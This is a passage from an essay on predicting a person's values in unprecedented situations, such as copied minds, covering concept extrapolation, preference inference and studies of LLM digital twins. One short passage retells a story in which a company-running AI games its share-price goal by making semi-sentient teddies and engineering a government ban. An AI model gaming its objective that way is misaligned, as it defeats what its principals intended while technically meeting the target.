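Now let o be the creation of one extra copy of Ana. Suppose she values somebody going without care at −40, and thinks the copy would raise the chance of this from 0.05 to 0.20. The impact is −40 × 0.15 = −6, so V(o) = r(o) − 6. If she values the existence of another willing person at 10, then V(o) = 4 and she is in favor. If a duplicate adds nothing for her, then V(o) = −6 and she is against.

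We could safely assume that r(o) was close to zero for the oxygen machines, since hardly anyone wants a catastrophe for its own sake. But for the copy, r(o) is what the caller wants to know, and we can't get it from Ana's record because everyone she has ever cared about had a unique past.

De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage from Hume that shows why inferring one value from another has to stop somewhere. A man exercises to keep his health, and wants his health because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Chains of instrumental values end in things that people value for their own sake. If something new might be one of those things, there is no further value to infer it from.

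A story in *Beyond the human training distribution* contains both kinds of problem. An AI that runs a company has learned from examples to maximize the share price. It starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. As the AI planned, the government bans making any more and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence, which are good listeners and excellent at running their owners' social media accounts.

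It is strange to ask whether the shareholders are better off, but we can answer using values they already have, by comparing what the teddies do for them with what they lost on the shares. But to decide whether anyone should make such creatures, most people would look for a comparison, such as pets, servants or the use of human tissue. According to the essay, their answer may depend a lot on which comparison comes to mind first.

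### When a concept splits

Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that it happens when the concepts behind someone's goals stop working because the world, or their understanding of it, has changed. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) calls this value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a goal.

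Often it is clear how an old concept applies to a new case. A car in a new color is still a car. Energy meant something slightly different after Einstein than it had for Newton, but the old concept had one obvious successor. The old concept of temperature, which covered both how hot a thing was and how hot it felt, has split into a quantity that physicists define using energy and entropy, and a sensation that neuroscientists study.

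Armstrong's simplest example comes from image recognition. A program trains on pictures of a zero above a zero, labeled "zero", and a one above a one, labeled "one". It is then given a picture of a zero above a one. The correct label is unclear, because the training labels could have referred to either the top digit or the bottom one. More mixed pictures without labels would show the program that the two digits can differ, but not which one the labels refer to. Similarly, a model of Ana can learn from philosophy books that memory, body and personality might be separated, without learning which of them she cares about.

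New combinations of familiar features are a more hopeful case. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a relevant result for a class of statistical models. Suppose that situations differ in ten yes-or-no features, which affect the outcome only singly or in pairs. Under the paper's assumptions, if two models are equivalent on the 56 combinations with at most two features present, they are equivalent on all 1,024 possible combinations. The theorem isn't about human values, and testing only those 56 combinations wouldn't detect an unexpected effect of three features together. But it suggests why near novelty can be manageable. The live video feed on Ana's ward, for example, only combines things she already knows. Sharing all your memories with another living person is harder to predict from because it isn't a feature of any situation she has known, so there is no earlier combination to build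 on.

### Ten strangers or a thousand copies

Suppose a fire breaks out on Ana's ward, with four patients in one bay and two in another, and she can reach only one bay in time. She goes to the four. Two rules explain her choice equally well, because they give the same totals on any ward that has ever existed. Under "count persons", she should save the larger number of distinct persons, with all copies of one person counting as one. Under "count lives lived", she should save the larger number of lives in progress, whoever is living them. Someone who thinks that each copy is a separate person will get the same total as under the second rule.

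Now she must choose between saving ten strangers and saving a thousand copies of one person. She should save the strangers if she counts all the copies as one person, but the copies if she counts each one as a separate life.

More questions about ordinary wards will not help a forecaster decide between the two rules. If she starts by thinking that they are equally likely, her odds are even. Using Bayes' theorem, she then multiplies the odds by each answer's probability under one rule divided by its probability under the other. Every answer in Ana's record is equally probable under both rules, so she multiplies by 1 each time, and the odds are still even after ten thousand answers.

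Ana might also care about both totals. Let w be the weight she puts on persons and 1 − w the weight on lives. Every value of w from 0 to 1 fits her record. The strangers always score 10, and the copies score w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1000, or 1000 − 999w. The strangers score higher only if w is above about 0.991. If a model uses w = 0.5 as a neutral setting, the copies score 500.5 and the strangers score 10. That large gap comes from a weight the model chose without any evidence from Ana.

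Splits like this have happened without any new technology. A slide in Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian who was a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. For most of that decade he could be loyal to Croatia, to the party and to Yugoslavia without having to rank them. In 1991 Croatia declared independence and war followed. An observer might have learned very little from years of his earlier behavior about which side he would take, but someone could at least have asked him what he would do if Croatia left.

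### What her reasons can add

A remark from Ana about why she saves people could break the tie. If she says in her interview that she fights for every patient because nobody can replace them, that seems to favor counting persons, since a copy comes close to being a replacement. If she says it's because every patient can suffer, that favors counting lives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she would make the remark about replacement with probability 0.6 if she counted persons and 0.3 if she counted lives. Hearing it would then raise the forecaster's confidence that she counts persons from one half to two thirds.

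That is a real but small gain, because Ana made the remark about patients who were all irreplaceable and all able to suffer, so she had no reason to choose her words with copies in mind. She may well believe both things and have mentioned the one that came to mind first. Hall and colleagues' clipboard experiment suggests that reasons she gave only when pressed to defend an answer would count for even less.

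Instrumental reasons are more helpful because they make De Font-Reaulx's formula usable again. If Ana wants to save the larger group because that spares more families from grief, she should save the strangers, unless the copies have since made friends of their own. The strangers have ten families between them, while the thousand copies may have only one. The difficulty returns if a caller keeps asking why and Ana finally answers that each of them is somebody, because "somebody" is ambiguous about copies in the same way as "person".

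### Choosing the simplest rule

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. A forecaster could try this with Ana, but it isn't obvious which of her two rules is simpler. "Count lives" is shorter if we describe the world in terms of bodies and experiences, because "count persons" needs a further test for when two lives belong to the same person. But "count persons" may be shorter if we use characters and memories instead, since a thousand copies share one character. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the shortest description of a thing depends on the language used, and that the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Ana's rules are so close in length that a change of language could easily reverse which one is shorter.

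Their main result concerns a different ambiguity, which is how much of a person's behaviour comes from her values and how much from her mistakes. De Font-Reaulx illustrates it with a man called Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores every possible action in every situation by how much she values it. The planner p, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns those scores into her behavior, π = p(R). They assume that an AI already knows π completely, so it can predict what she will do in every situation. It still can't work out R, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behavior.

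Choosing the simplest pair may not rule out the silly ones, because some of them are very simple. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. In one silly pair, Ana values nothing and just does what she does. In another, she values only doing whatever she in fact does, and she is perfectly rational about it. In a third, she values the reverse and always picks the worst option by her own standards. Describing any of these pairs takes little more than describing her behavior, and any correct explanation must be able to generate that behavior anyway.

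A sensible explanation also has to specify her errors. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for things, and the explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones.

A good objection to the conjecture is that if Ana's brain really does weigh up what she wants and make characteristic mistakes, the shortest program that produces her behavior may consist of her values and her mistakes. The silly explanations would then contain the sensible one plus a few extra lines. The conjecture's reasoning would also cause trouble in physics, where physicists don't usually worry that simplicity favors replacing the laws of nature with a rule that everything happens as it does, followed by a complete history of the universe.

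The paper's other example, which is harder to dismiss, reverses both parts of the sensible pair, so that Ana wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and her planner reliably works against her. Her behavior is unchanged, and the new description is only a few symbols longer. A strict preference for the shortest program would rule it out, just as scientists reject pointless double negatives elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann think that such a small difference can't be trusted, because a reasonable change of programming language could produce one just as large.

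All these pairs predict the same behavior, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants Ana's immediate reply and already has a good model of what she does. It matters when predicting her reflective reply, because that requires removing her mistakes. Suppose we knew that Ana would save the ten strangers. She may count persons and have reasoned well, or she may count lives but not feel that a thousand deaths are a hundred times worse than ten. After long reflection, she would still save the strangers in the first case but might save the copies in the second. We can't tell which case is true from her present choice, even if an emulation predicts it perfectly.

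### How people extend concepts together

Most of us can distinguish our friends' goals from their mistakes, and we often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observing behavior alone. One such assumption might be that people don't generally work against their own goals, which would rule out the reversed Ana.

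Shared habits of this sort also limit how people extend a concept. Her record fits a rule that copies count only if someone made them on a Tuesday, but no human being would extend her values that way. A language model may have picked up some of the same habits, since *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that training on human writing plausibly gives AIs many human-like traits. These habits eliminate nearly all the rules that fit the record, but "count persons" and "count lives" both remain, because thoughtful people extend their concern for others in both ways.

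Armstrong is fairly optimistic about human extrapolation. One of his favorite examples is the American Declaration of Independence, which held in 1776 that all men are created equal. Its writers did not have votes for women in mind, but he thinks a relatively straight line leads from that phrase to women's suffrage. The line is much easier to see in hindsight. A forecaster in 1776 could also have extended the phrase only to men who owned property, as most states' voting laws did for decades. Women did not get the vote nationwide until 1920. The example shows that people can extend a value a long way and be glad of the result, but a forecaster needs to know in advance where it will lead them.

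He doesn't claim to have a reliable method for that. In the AXRP interview he lists several candidates, including asking people for feedback at each step, choosing the simplest extension each time, and starting from people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own values. He expects to learn which ones work mainly by experiment. His group has published a test for image classifiers. When a classifier detects that features that used to occur together no longer do, it must produce several possible meanings for its goal, where an ordinary classifier would settle on one. A model of Ana could do the same with the fire. Its output would be that she saves the strangers if copies of one person count once, and the copies if each of them counts, and that her interview doesn't show which she believes.

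## What a language model supplies when it knows too little about the person

If asked about the fire, a language model answering as Ana would probably say she would save either the strangers or the copies, and give a reason that sounds like her, rather than explain that her interview leaves the question open. Something other than her interview must therefore determine the choice.

### How the model continues Ana's text

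Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling a die with billions of sides, where more likely words appear on more sides. Ana's digital twin is a language model continuing a text that begins with her interview.

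These invented numbers show how the interview might affect two answers. On whether a hospital needs a patient's permission to share her records, pages of Ana's views on patients' rights might raise the model's probability of answering yes from 0.75 to 0.97. On whether the law should limit copies, the interview might raise it only from 0.70 to 0.72. Both answers will still sound like Ana, because every page of the interview shows how she talks.

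*Conditioning Predictive Models (2023)* describes a prompt as evidence from which the model infers what kind of situation would have produced the text. Suppose the text says that a researcher called Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, a common reason for moving. But Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with that information would look for another explanation, such as an earthquake. The first explanation is no vaguer than the second, but it substitutes a common reason for the real one. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* similarly warns that telling a model someone is 65 may lead it to assume retirement, poor health and a certain income, though nobody mentioned them.

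A model's answers about copied minds depend on its later training as well as on the fiction and philosophy in its training data. In that later stage, companies adjust the model to follow instructions and to give replies that human raters approve of. The raters were judging an assistant, and the model may keep an assistant's habits when it answers as somebody else. Ana's twin called for a limit on copies and someone to apply to. That answer could reflect a nurse's worry about dependants or an assistant's learned habit of avoiding extreme positions.

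### How far a weak clue should move a prediction

Falling back on what is usual is not a mistake in itself, and a good statistician with little information would do the same. Suppose people's answers to the question about limiting copies average 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5. A forecaster reduces Ana's interview to one number, such as how strongly she feels about duties to dependants, and finds that she is 2 standard deviations above the average person. The standard formula is then:

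prediction = average + correlation × Ana's standardized score × spread

The correlation measures how closely people's feelings about dependants go with their answers about copies. If it is 0.7, the prediction is 4 + 0.7 × 2 × 1.5 = 6.1. If it is 0.1, the prediction is 4 + 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.3. A weaker correlation pulls the prediction closer to the average of 4, which statisticians call shrinkage.

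A sound forecaster would also become less certain as the correlation falls. The remaining uncertainty is spread × √(1 − correlation²), which is about 1.07 when the correlation is 0.7 and about 1.49 when it is 0.1. In the first case, if answers follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of people with Ana's score will answer between 4.0 and 8.2. In the second, the range is 1.3 to 7.3, and the forecaster knows hardly more about Ana than about a stranger. A single reply from a digital twin, such as "There should be a limit," doesn't show whether the interview strongly supports that answer or barely touches on it.

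With an unprecedented question, the average is a guess too. Suppose the true average is 6. The forecaster with the weak correlation should have said 6.3, so the wrong average shifted the prediction by 2 points, while everything in Ana's interview moved it by only 0.3. If the guessed average could easily be 2 points out in either direction, the total uncertainty rises to √(1.49² + 2²), or about 2.5. A survey could replace the guess with a measured average, but it couldn't measure the average of reflective replies.

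### What a long record added in nineteen studies

On ordinary questions, researchers can measure how much a record of the person helps. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with people from an earlier project, Twin-2K-500, who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in at least one of 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. The researchers preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, asked it the new questions as that person's "digital twin", and compared its answers with the person's own on 164 outcomes.

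They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If Ana says 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin says 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

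| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Five hundred answers therefore improved accuracy by 0.014 over the default answer, and their advantage over demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The random answers show how generous the accuracy measure is. (The default answers have some correlation with people's because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

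The record was more useful for ranking people. Peng and colleagues explain how it can improve the ranking without improving accuracy. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model with only the demographics might predict 3 for both. With the full record it might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order, but each prediction is still off by one point. Even the ranking was weak. A correlation of 0.2 would put Ana's predicted answer about copies at 4.6, with an uncertainty of 1.47.

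The twins were often wrong about the average as well. Their average answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error you would expect from estimating the human average by asking ten people. The questions were about hiring and privacy, topics on which people have written a great deal.

The language model does not account for all of this. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the same records, and even with up to 650 participants' actual answers to each new question, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. Much of what makes people's answers differ was apparently missing from the 500 questions or too erratic to predict. The twins ranked people about as well as the conventional program did after training on roughly 180 participants' answers, which is impressive because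 the twins had no answers to the new questions to learn from.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors and call the most basic one "insufficient individuation." The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the default answer (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answer of the person it was supposed to represent (0.252 away).

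The shrinkage formula justifies some of this narrowing. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions vary only a fifth as much as people's answers do. Whenever the correlation is below 0.5, predictions that vary as widely as people's answers have a larger average squared error than giving everyone the average. Too little variety is a serious defect if the twins are standing in for a population, but it may be sensible caution if the aim is to predict Ana. Someone may then mistake a cautious, average answer for her personal opinion. Comparing it with the model's answer when her record is removed can help catch this mistake.

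The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were only 0.132 away from those of a model given only the person's demographics, so Ana's twin may mostly answer as a typical 54-year-old nurse would. The twins also had a representation bias, as they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The ideological biases matter most for questions about machines. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins gave answers that were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Their answers also showed more belief that people are fair and more support for government regulation of hidden fees. The twins' answers correlated less with people's where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, and the twins seemed to favor that answer. A model with these biases could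 make a society run by machines seem more popular than it would be. Using more twins wouldn't correct this, because they would all share the same biases.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to get them all right, and they avoided many common errors of judgment except when the experiment was famous. For example, people tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed no such tendency in a newly designed study but a strong one in a classic study, probably because the classic result was in their training text. Likewise, a twin might give the textbook reaction to Nozick's experience machine but fail to predict how the person it models would react to a machine that nobody has written about.

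### Why other twins scored much higher

Park and colleagues' results seem to contradict these findings, but much of the contrast with the correlation of 0.2 comes from what the two groups measured. The 2024 version of their study reported that twins built from two-hour interviews reached 85 percent relative accuracy on the General Social Survey. The current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports even better results.

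Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities (2026)* explains that a score of 1.0 means the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. The adjustment is reasonable, since no twin should have to predict a participant's changes of mind. But it makes scores look high when giving everyone the most common answer would already match many of their answers. In the current version of Park and colleagues' study, people repeated 79.5 percent of their answers after two weeks. Twins with both an interview and survey answers matched 72.8 percent, a relative accuracy of 92 percent. Giving everyone the most common answer would match 59.3 percent, a relative accuracy of 75 percent.

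Predicting the most common answer scores 20.2 percentage points below the person's own consistency, and a better measure is how much of that gap the record closes. Twins with the combined record closed 13.5 points of it, or about two thirds. Twins with only the interview closed half, and twins with only demographics closed hardly any.

Peng and colleagues point out that the two groups also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compared people with each other on one question at a time, whereas Park and colleagues compared each person's answers across questions. Suppose nearly everyone answers three questions with about 9, 5 and 1. A model that predicts 9, 5 and 1 for every person will correlate almost perfectly with each of them, even though its predictions don't distinguish between them. Something like this happened with Park and colleagues' personality scores. Twins given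 only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with the people they represented, but their average error was the same as that from predicting the average score for everyone.

The questions were different too. The interviews had already covered many of the survey's subjects. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict answers about exercise. When participants played economic games for real money, a rich record didn't help. The average error was 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.29 for twins with the combined record, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice.

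Measurement doesn't explain everything, however. Twins with the combined record agreed with their owners on 73 percent of survey answers and with the default answer on 64 percent. For twins with only demographics it was the other way round, at 61 and 75 percent. The combined record also roughly halved seven of the eight statistical distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including biased averages and too little variety, and left hyper-rationality where it was. These are real gains on familiar subjects. (Three of the study's authors are cofounders of Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.)

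It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer model. Peng and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, but they tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models on their own questions, and none had a higher correlation than the 0.232 they got from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

### More information and newer models

When a model gives a default answer because it knows too little about a person, a longer record of that person may not make the answer more accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested this with Facebook posts. Four models, GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, read a person's posts and then filled in a personality questionnaire as that person. Their answers were not consistently better than those they gave without any posts, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error.

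The relevance of a person's record seems to matter more than its length. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, models given only the survey answers most closely related to personality predicted personality scores almost as well as models given the whole record, and sometimes better. That is promising for near novelty, because an interviewer can ask Ana about cameras and privacy before anyone asks her twin about a video feed on the ward. It isn't clear which of her experiences would be relevant to questions about copies.

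The same paper tested several models from 2026. On a set of classic reasoning problems, the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers to a single question was mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks it was no better than chance. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 well-known biases, compared with 5 to 7 for the other models, so a newer model can behave more like people in general. But some gaps were large. In a scenario about a vaccine that carries its own risk, around 45 percent of people typically refuse it, while the share of twins who refused ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 percent across five of the models.

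A model can also reproduce how people respond on average without predicting how one person differs from that average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 project, with twins based on GPT-4.1-mini. In one experiment, changing how the options were framed shifted people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' choices by 0.94. Wang and colleagues then checked whether the twins predicted who would be above or below the average among people who had seen the same wording. The correlation was 0.003 in that experiment, and the median across the experiments was 0.028.

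On questions about copies, a twin might correctly predict that people are stricter when a caller says "new people" than when he says "backups", but not whether Ana is stricter than her neighbor. Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with six models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party ought to help. They conclude that newer models and richer records improve performance in some ways but don't reliably reduce the number of people researchers need to ask.

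### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

The default answer can be badly wrong even about people in general, if the question resembles a familiar one but means something else. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios, which came from published research, were too close to the model's training text. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of them, which greatly changed the meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70b and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments.

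In one scenario, someone cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him. People rated this −2.9 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9. When the purpose was to shave him, people's average rose to 0.5, but the model's rating only rose to −3.8. People approved of campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones, while GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns 3.8 or higher.

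Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher across the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 across the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's average rating of a scenario by 2.2 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4 and Centaur's by 1.25.

One of the reworded scenarios came close to far novelty. In the original, a man stops his wife from leaving home or seeing other people. People rated this −3.0 and GPT-4o-mini rated it −4.0. In the new version, he stops her from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. People's average rating was almost exactly 0, and they disagreed much more than before. GPT-4o-mini still gave −3.7, applying the familiar judgment about controlling husbands to the new situation.

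A defender of simulation could fairly object that these models are old and that a current one would probably distinguish shaming from shaving. The results partly support this objection, because the changes affected Llama's and Centaur's answers more than those of the two GPT models. That difference also counts against the strict form of Schröder and colleagues' explanation, that language models generalize to similar strings of words and not to similar meanings. The models also had no information about any individual, so the experiment tested their default answers and not digital twins.

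But the objection doesn't restore confidence in the original correlation of 0.95, which seemed like excellent evidence until someone changed a few words in the scenarios. A newer model is trained on more text, including papers about these scenarios, so its success on them would be even weaker evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on answers people gave after the models' training ended.

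### Whose text is the model predicting?

The model may also be predicting an AI's answer rather than a person's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* starts from the idea that a language model predicts whatever text is most likely to follow, no matter who wrote it. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from human masters in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, if a prompt implies that a document about copied minds dates from 2090, and the model assigns a high probability to AI systems writing most documents by then, it may predict what an AI would write.

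The paper's main concern is that a model might imitate a dangerous superintelligence. For a forecaster, the problem would be that the answer gave the wrong author's opinions. In the paper's example, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI and then signed it as the work of "an AI writer". The paper acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because training as an assistant may have taught the model to call itself an AI.

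The paper's best guess about the models of 2023 was the reverse, that when asked about the future they mostly wrote as someone in the present pretending to live then. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for its own time even when told to write from a later date. More recent models may not make much use of dates either. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used survey data from the Covid pandemic and found that adding the date and the news of the time to the prompt hardly changed how well DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus predicted people's answers. So if someone asks Ana's twin how she would vote on copying in 2090, the reply may be a present-day writer's idea of 2090 in Ana's manner of speaking.

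The instruction to imitate Ana raises the same problem even when the prompt doesn't mention the future. Ana would never have written the continuation of a text that begins with an interview transcript and an instruction to answer as the person interviewed. On the open internet, the text after such an instruction is usually an AI assistant's impression of somebody. A model could predict that impression perfectly and still be wrong about Ana. None of the experiments with digital twins measured how often this happens. It may make little difference where the record is rich and relevant, because a good impression of Ana would then give her real answer.

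## Testing predictions on questions that were new when they were asked

We can find out whether an impression of Ana gives her real answers by asking her the same questions. Many published comparisons between models and people use questions from old surveys, whose results may already be in the model's training text.

Suppose a test has 100 survey questions, and the results for 80 of them were in the model's training text. The model gets 95 percent of those right and 60 percent of the other 20. Its overall score is 88 percent, but we should expect about 60 percent on questions that nobody has asked yet. Researchers usually can't tell which questions are in which group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* points out that the companies behind the largest models typically disclose only the date their training text ends.

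### Predicting first and asking afterwards

The solution is to make the prediction before anyone has answered the question. Suppose Ana's hospital plans to survey its staff next month, with a new question about live video feeds from the wards. Before the hospital sends out the survey, researchers choose a model, a prompt and a scoring method, generate a prediction for every member of staff, and file all of this in a public registry that records the date. The model can't have memorized the answers because nobody has given them yet, and the researchers can't try twenty prompts and report only the one that worked.

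The researchers should then compare the model's score with a simple baseline, such as predicting the most common answer for everyone or copying the result of the most similar question from last year. If the baseline does as well as the model, the model has added nothing. They should also ask some people the same question twice, as Park and colleagues did, to judge the model against people's own consistency.

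### Twenty-two questions in Baltimore

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran such a test with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of a new sample of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County. For each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's background details and answers to 258 questions, and had it answer the 2026 survey as that person. They registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before the survey went out, and 1,161 people then answered it.

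The main test covered 22 questions about topics such as local shops, transport, moving house and opening windows. Bafna and colleagues wanted to know whether simulated answers could help survey designers choose between possible questions, so they mostly looked at rankings. They ranked the 22 questions by their predicted average answer and compared that order with the order of the real averages. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They did the same for how much the answers varied and for the gaps between groups of people.

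| What the questions were ranked by | Twins | Most similar 2025 question | One half of the real sample against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
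| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The last column shows roughly how much there was to predict, based on comparing two random halves of the sample. The average answers fell in almost the same order in both halves, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.98 is the model's error, not noise in the survey. Still, 0.71 is a good result. The typical predicted average was only 0.06 away from the real one on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second baseline, the average of last year's questions on the same topic, had a rank correlation of only 0.19.

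Both baselines were crude, though. One program looked for the most similar question by comparing only the wording. It matched a question about how often people walk with one about how often they attend religious services, and a question about where they would like to live in three years with one about their gender. A survey expert with last year's results might have done far better than 0.22, but the study didn't include one.

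The twins did worse on variance, because they agreed with each other much more than people do. For example, 85 percent of them answered that they walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real residents. They also failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, partly because the two groups' answers about windows and shops hardly differed. But copying minds could easily become a political issue, and this test is no evidence that twins would predict how people would divide over it.

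Bafna and colleagues discovered afterwards that a coding error had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. The figures above include those answers. With the predictions as registered, the correlation for averages falls to 0.62, and the one for employment falls to 0.43 and no longer passes the threshold set in advance. The one for ideology rises to 0.36 but still doesn't pass. The corrected figures are probably fairer, since the model had produced all the answers before the survey, but registration is meant to prevent researchers from making such choices later. The test also had only 22 questions, so the 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.71 is wide, running from 0.34 to 0.90.

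### How new the Baltimore questions were

Ten of the 22 questions had already appeared in the 2024 survey, so their earlier results could have influenced the model. One of the ten, whether people had opened any windows in the past 24 hours, had also been in the 2025 survey. Each twin repeated its owner's old answer, which gave a prediction of 64 percent. The actual figure in 2026 was 37.5 percent.

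Of the other twelve questions, three were old questions with new answer options and nine were entirely new. Across these twelve, the correlation between predicted and actual average answers was 0.80, higher than for the full set. For the nine entirely new questions, the averages listed in the paper give a correlation of about 0.95. Nine questions are too few to give a precise figure, but memory of earlier surveys clearly doesn't explain the model's success.

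That is good evidence that a language model can predict average answers to a question nobody has asked before. But the questions were new only to the survey. Most were about everyday experiences, such as opening a window or going to a shop, which are familiar to everyone in Baltimore and which people have written about at length. The closest to an exception was a question about fear of deportation. The twins' average for it was 0.02 and the real average was 0.16, the largest error among the nine questions.

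The largest errors overall came on questions about something particular to the person, such as how many neighbors she knows by name or where she would go if she moved. The twins also showed more general knowledge than the people they modeled. In a separate exercise on eleven local neighborhoods, the model predicted that 4 percent of residents would know nothing about a place called Homeland, but 56 percent said they knew nothing about it. A twin with this fault will tend to give opinions about copied minds even when the person it models wouldn't understand the question.

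### Averages and individuals

The Baltimore survey samples different people each year, so Bafna and colleagues could not compare any twin with the person it simulated. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling simulated answers among people would not change the average. The correlation of 0.71 would be the same if Ana's twin and her neighbor's twin had swapped answers.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested predictions of whether individual people would say they would buy each of 40 products at a stated price, such as a box of Capri Sun juice pouches for $9.43. The researchers developed their method on 20 people and 20 products, then tested it on 30 other people and the remaining 20 products. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, read each person's full survey record and predicted 57 percent of the yes-or-no answers correctly. When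 the same people answered the same questions in a later survey, its predictions matched 56 percent of their new answers. Tossing a coin would score 50 percent. The people themselves gave the same answer both times in 85 percent of cases.

The researchers then replaced the full record with the person's answers to seven questions about spending habits and taste in brands, plus rules for when each answer should count. Accuracy rose to 62 and 63 percent. Three other models, including the larger GPT-5.4, did not reliably improve on the small one when given the full record. The answers already existed in a public dataset when the models were tested. But any leak into the training text would have helped the models, which makes the low scores more convincing.

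In nineteen preregistered studies, Peng and colleagues also compared people's answers to new questions with those of their digital twins, and found a correlation of about 0.2. So the evidence for predicting individuals' answers to new questions is much weaker than the evidence for predicting averages, even on everyday subjects such as fruit juice.

### New experiments and new products

A survey experiment gives random groups different texts to read and then asks everybody the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the effect of the text. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, or 0.91 after a correction for noise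 in the human data. The corrected correlation was 0.94 for experiments that were unpublished at the model's training cutoff.

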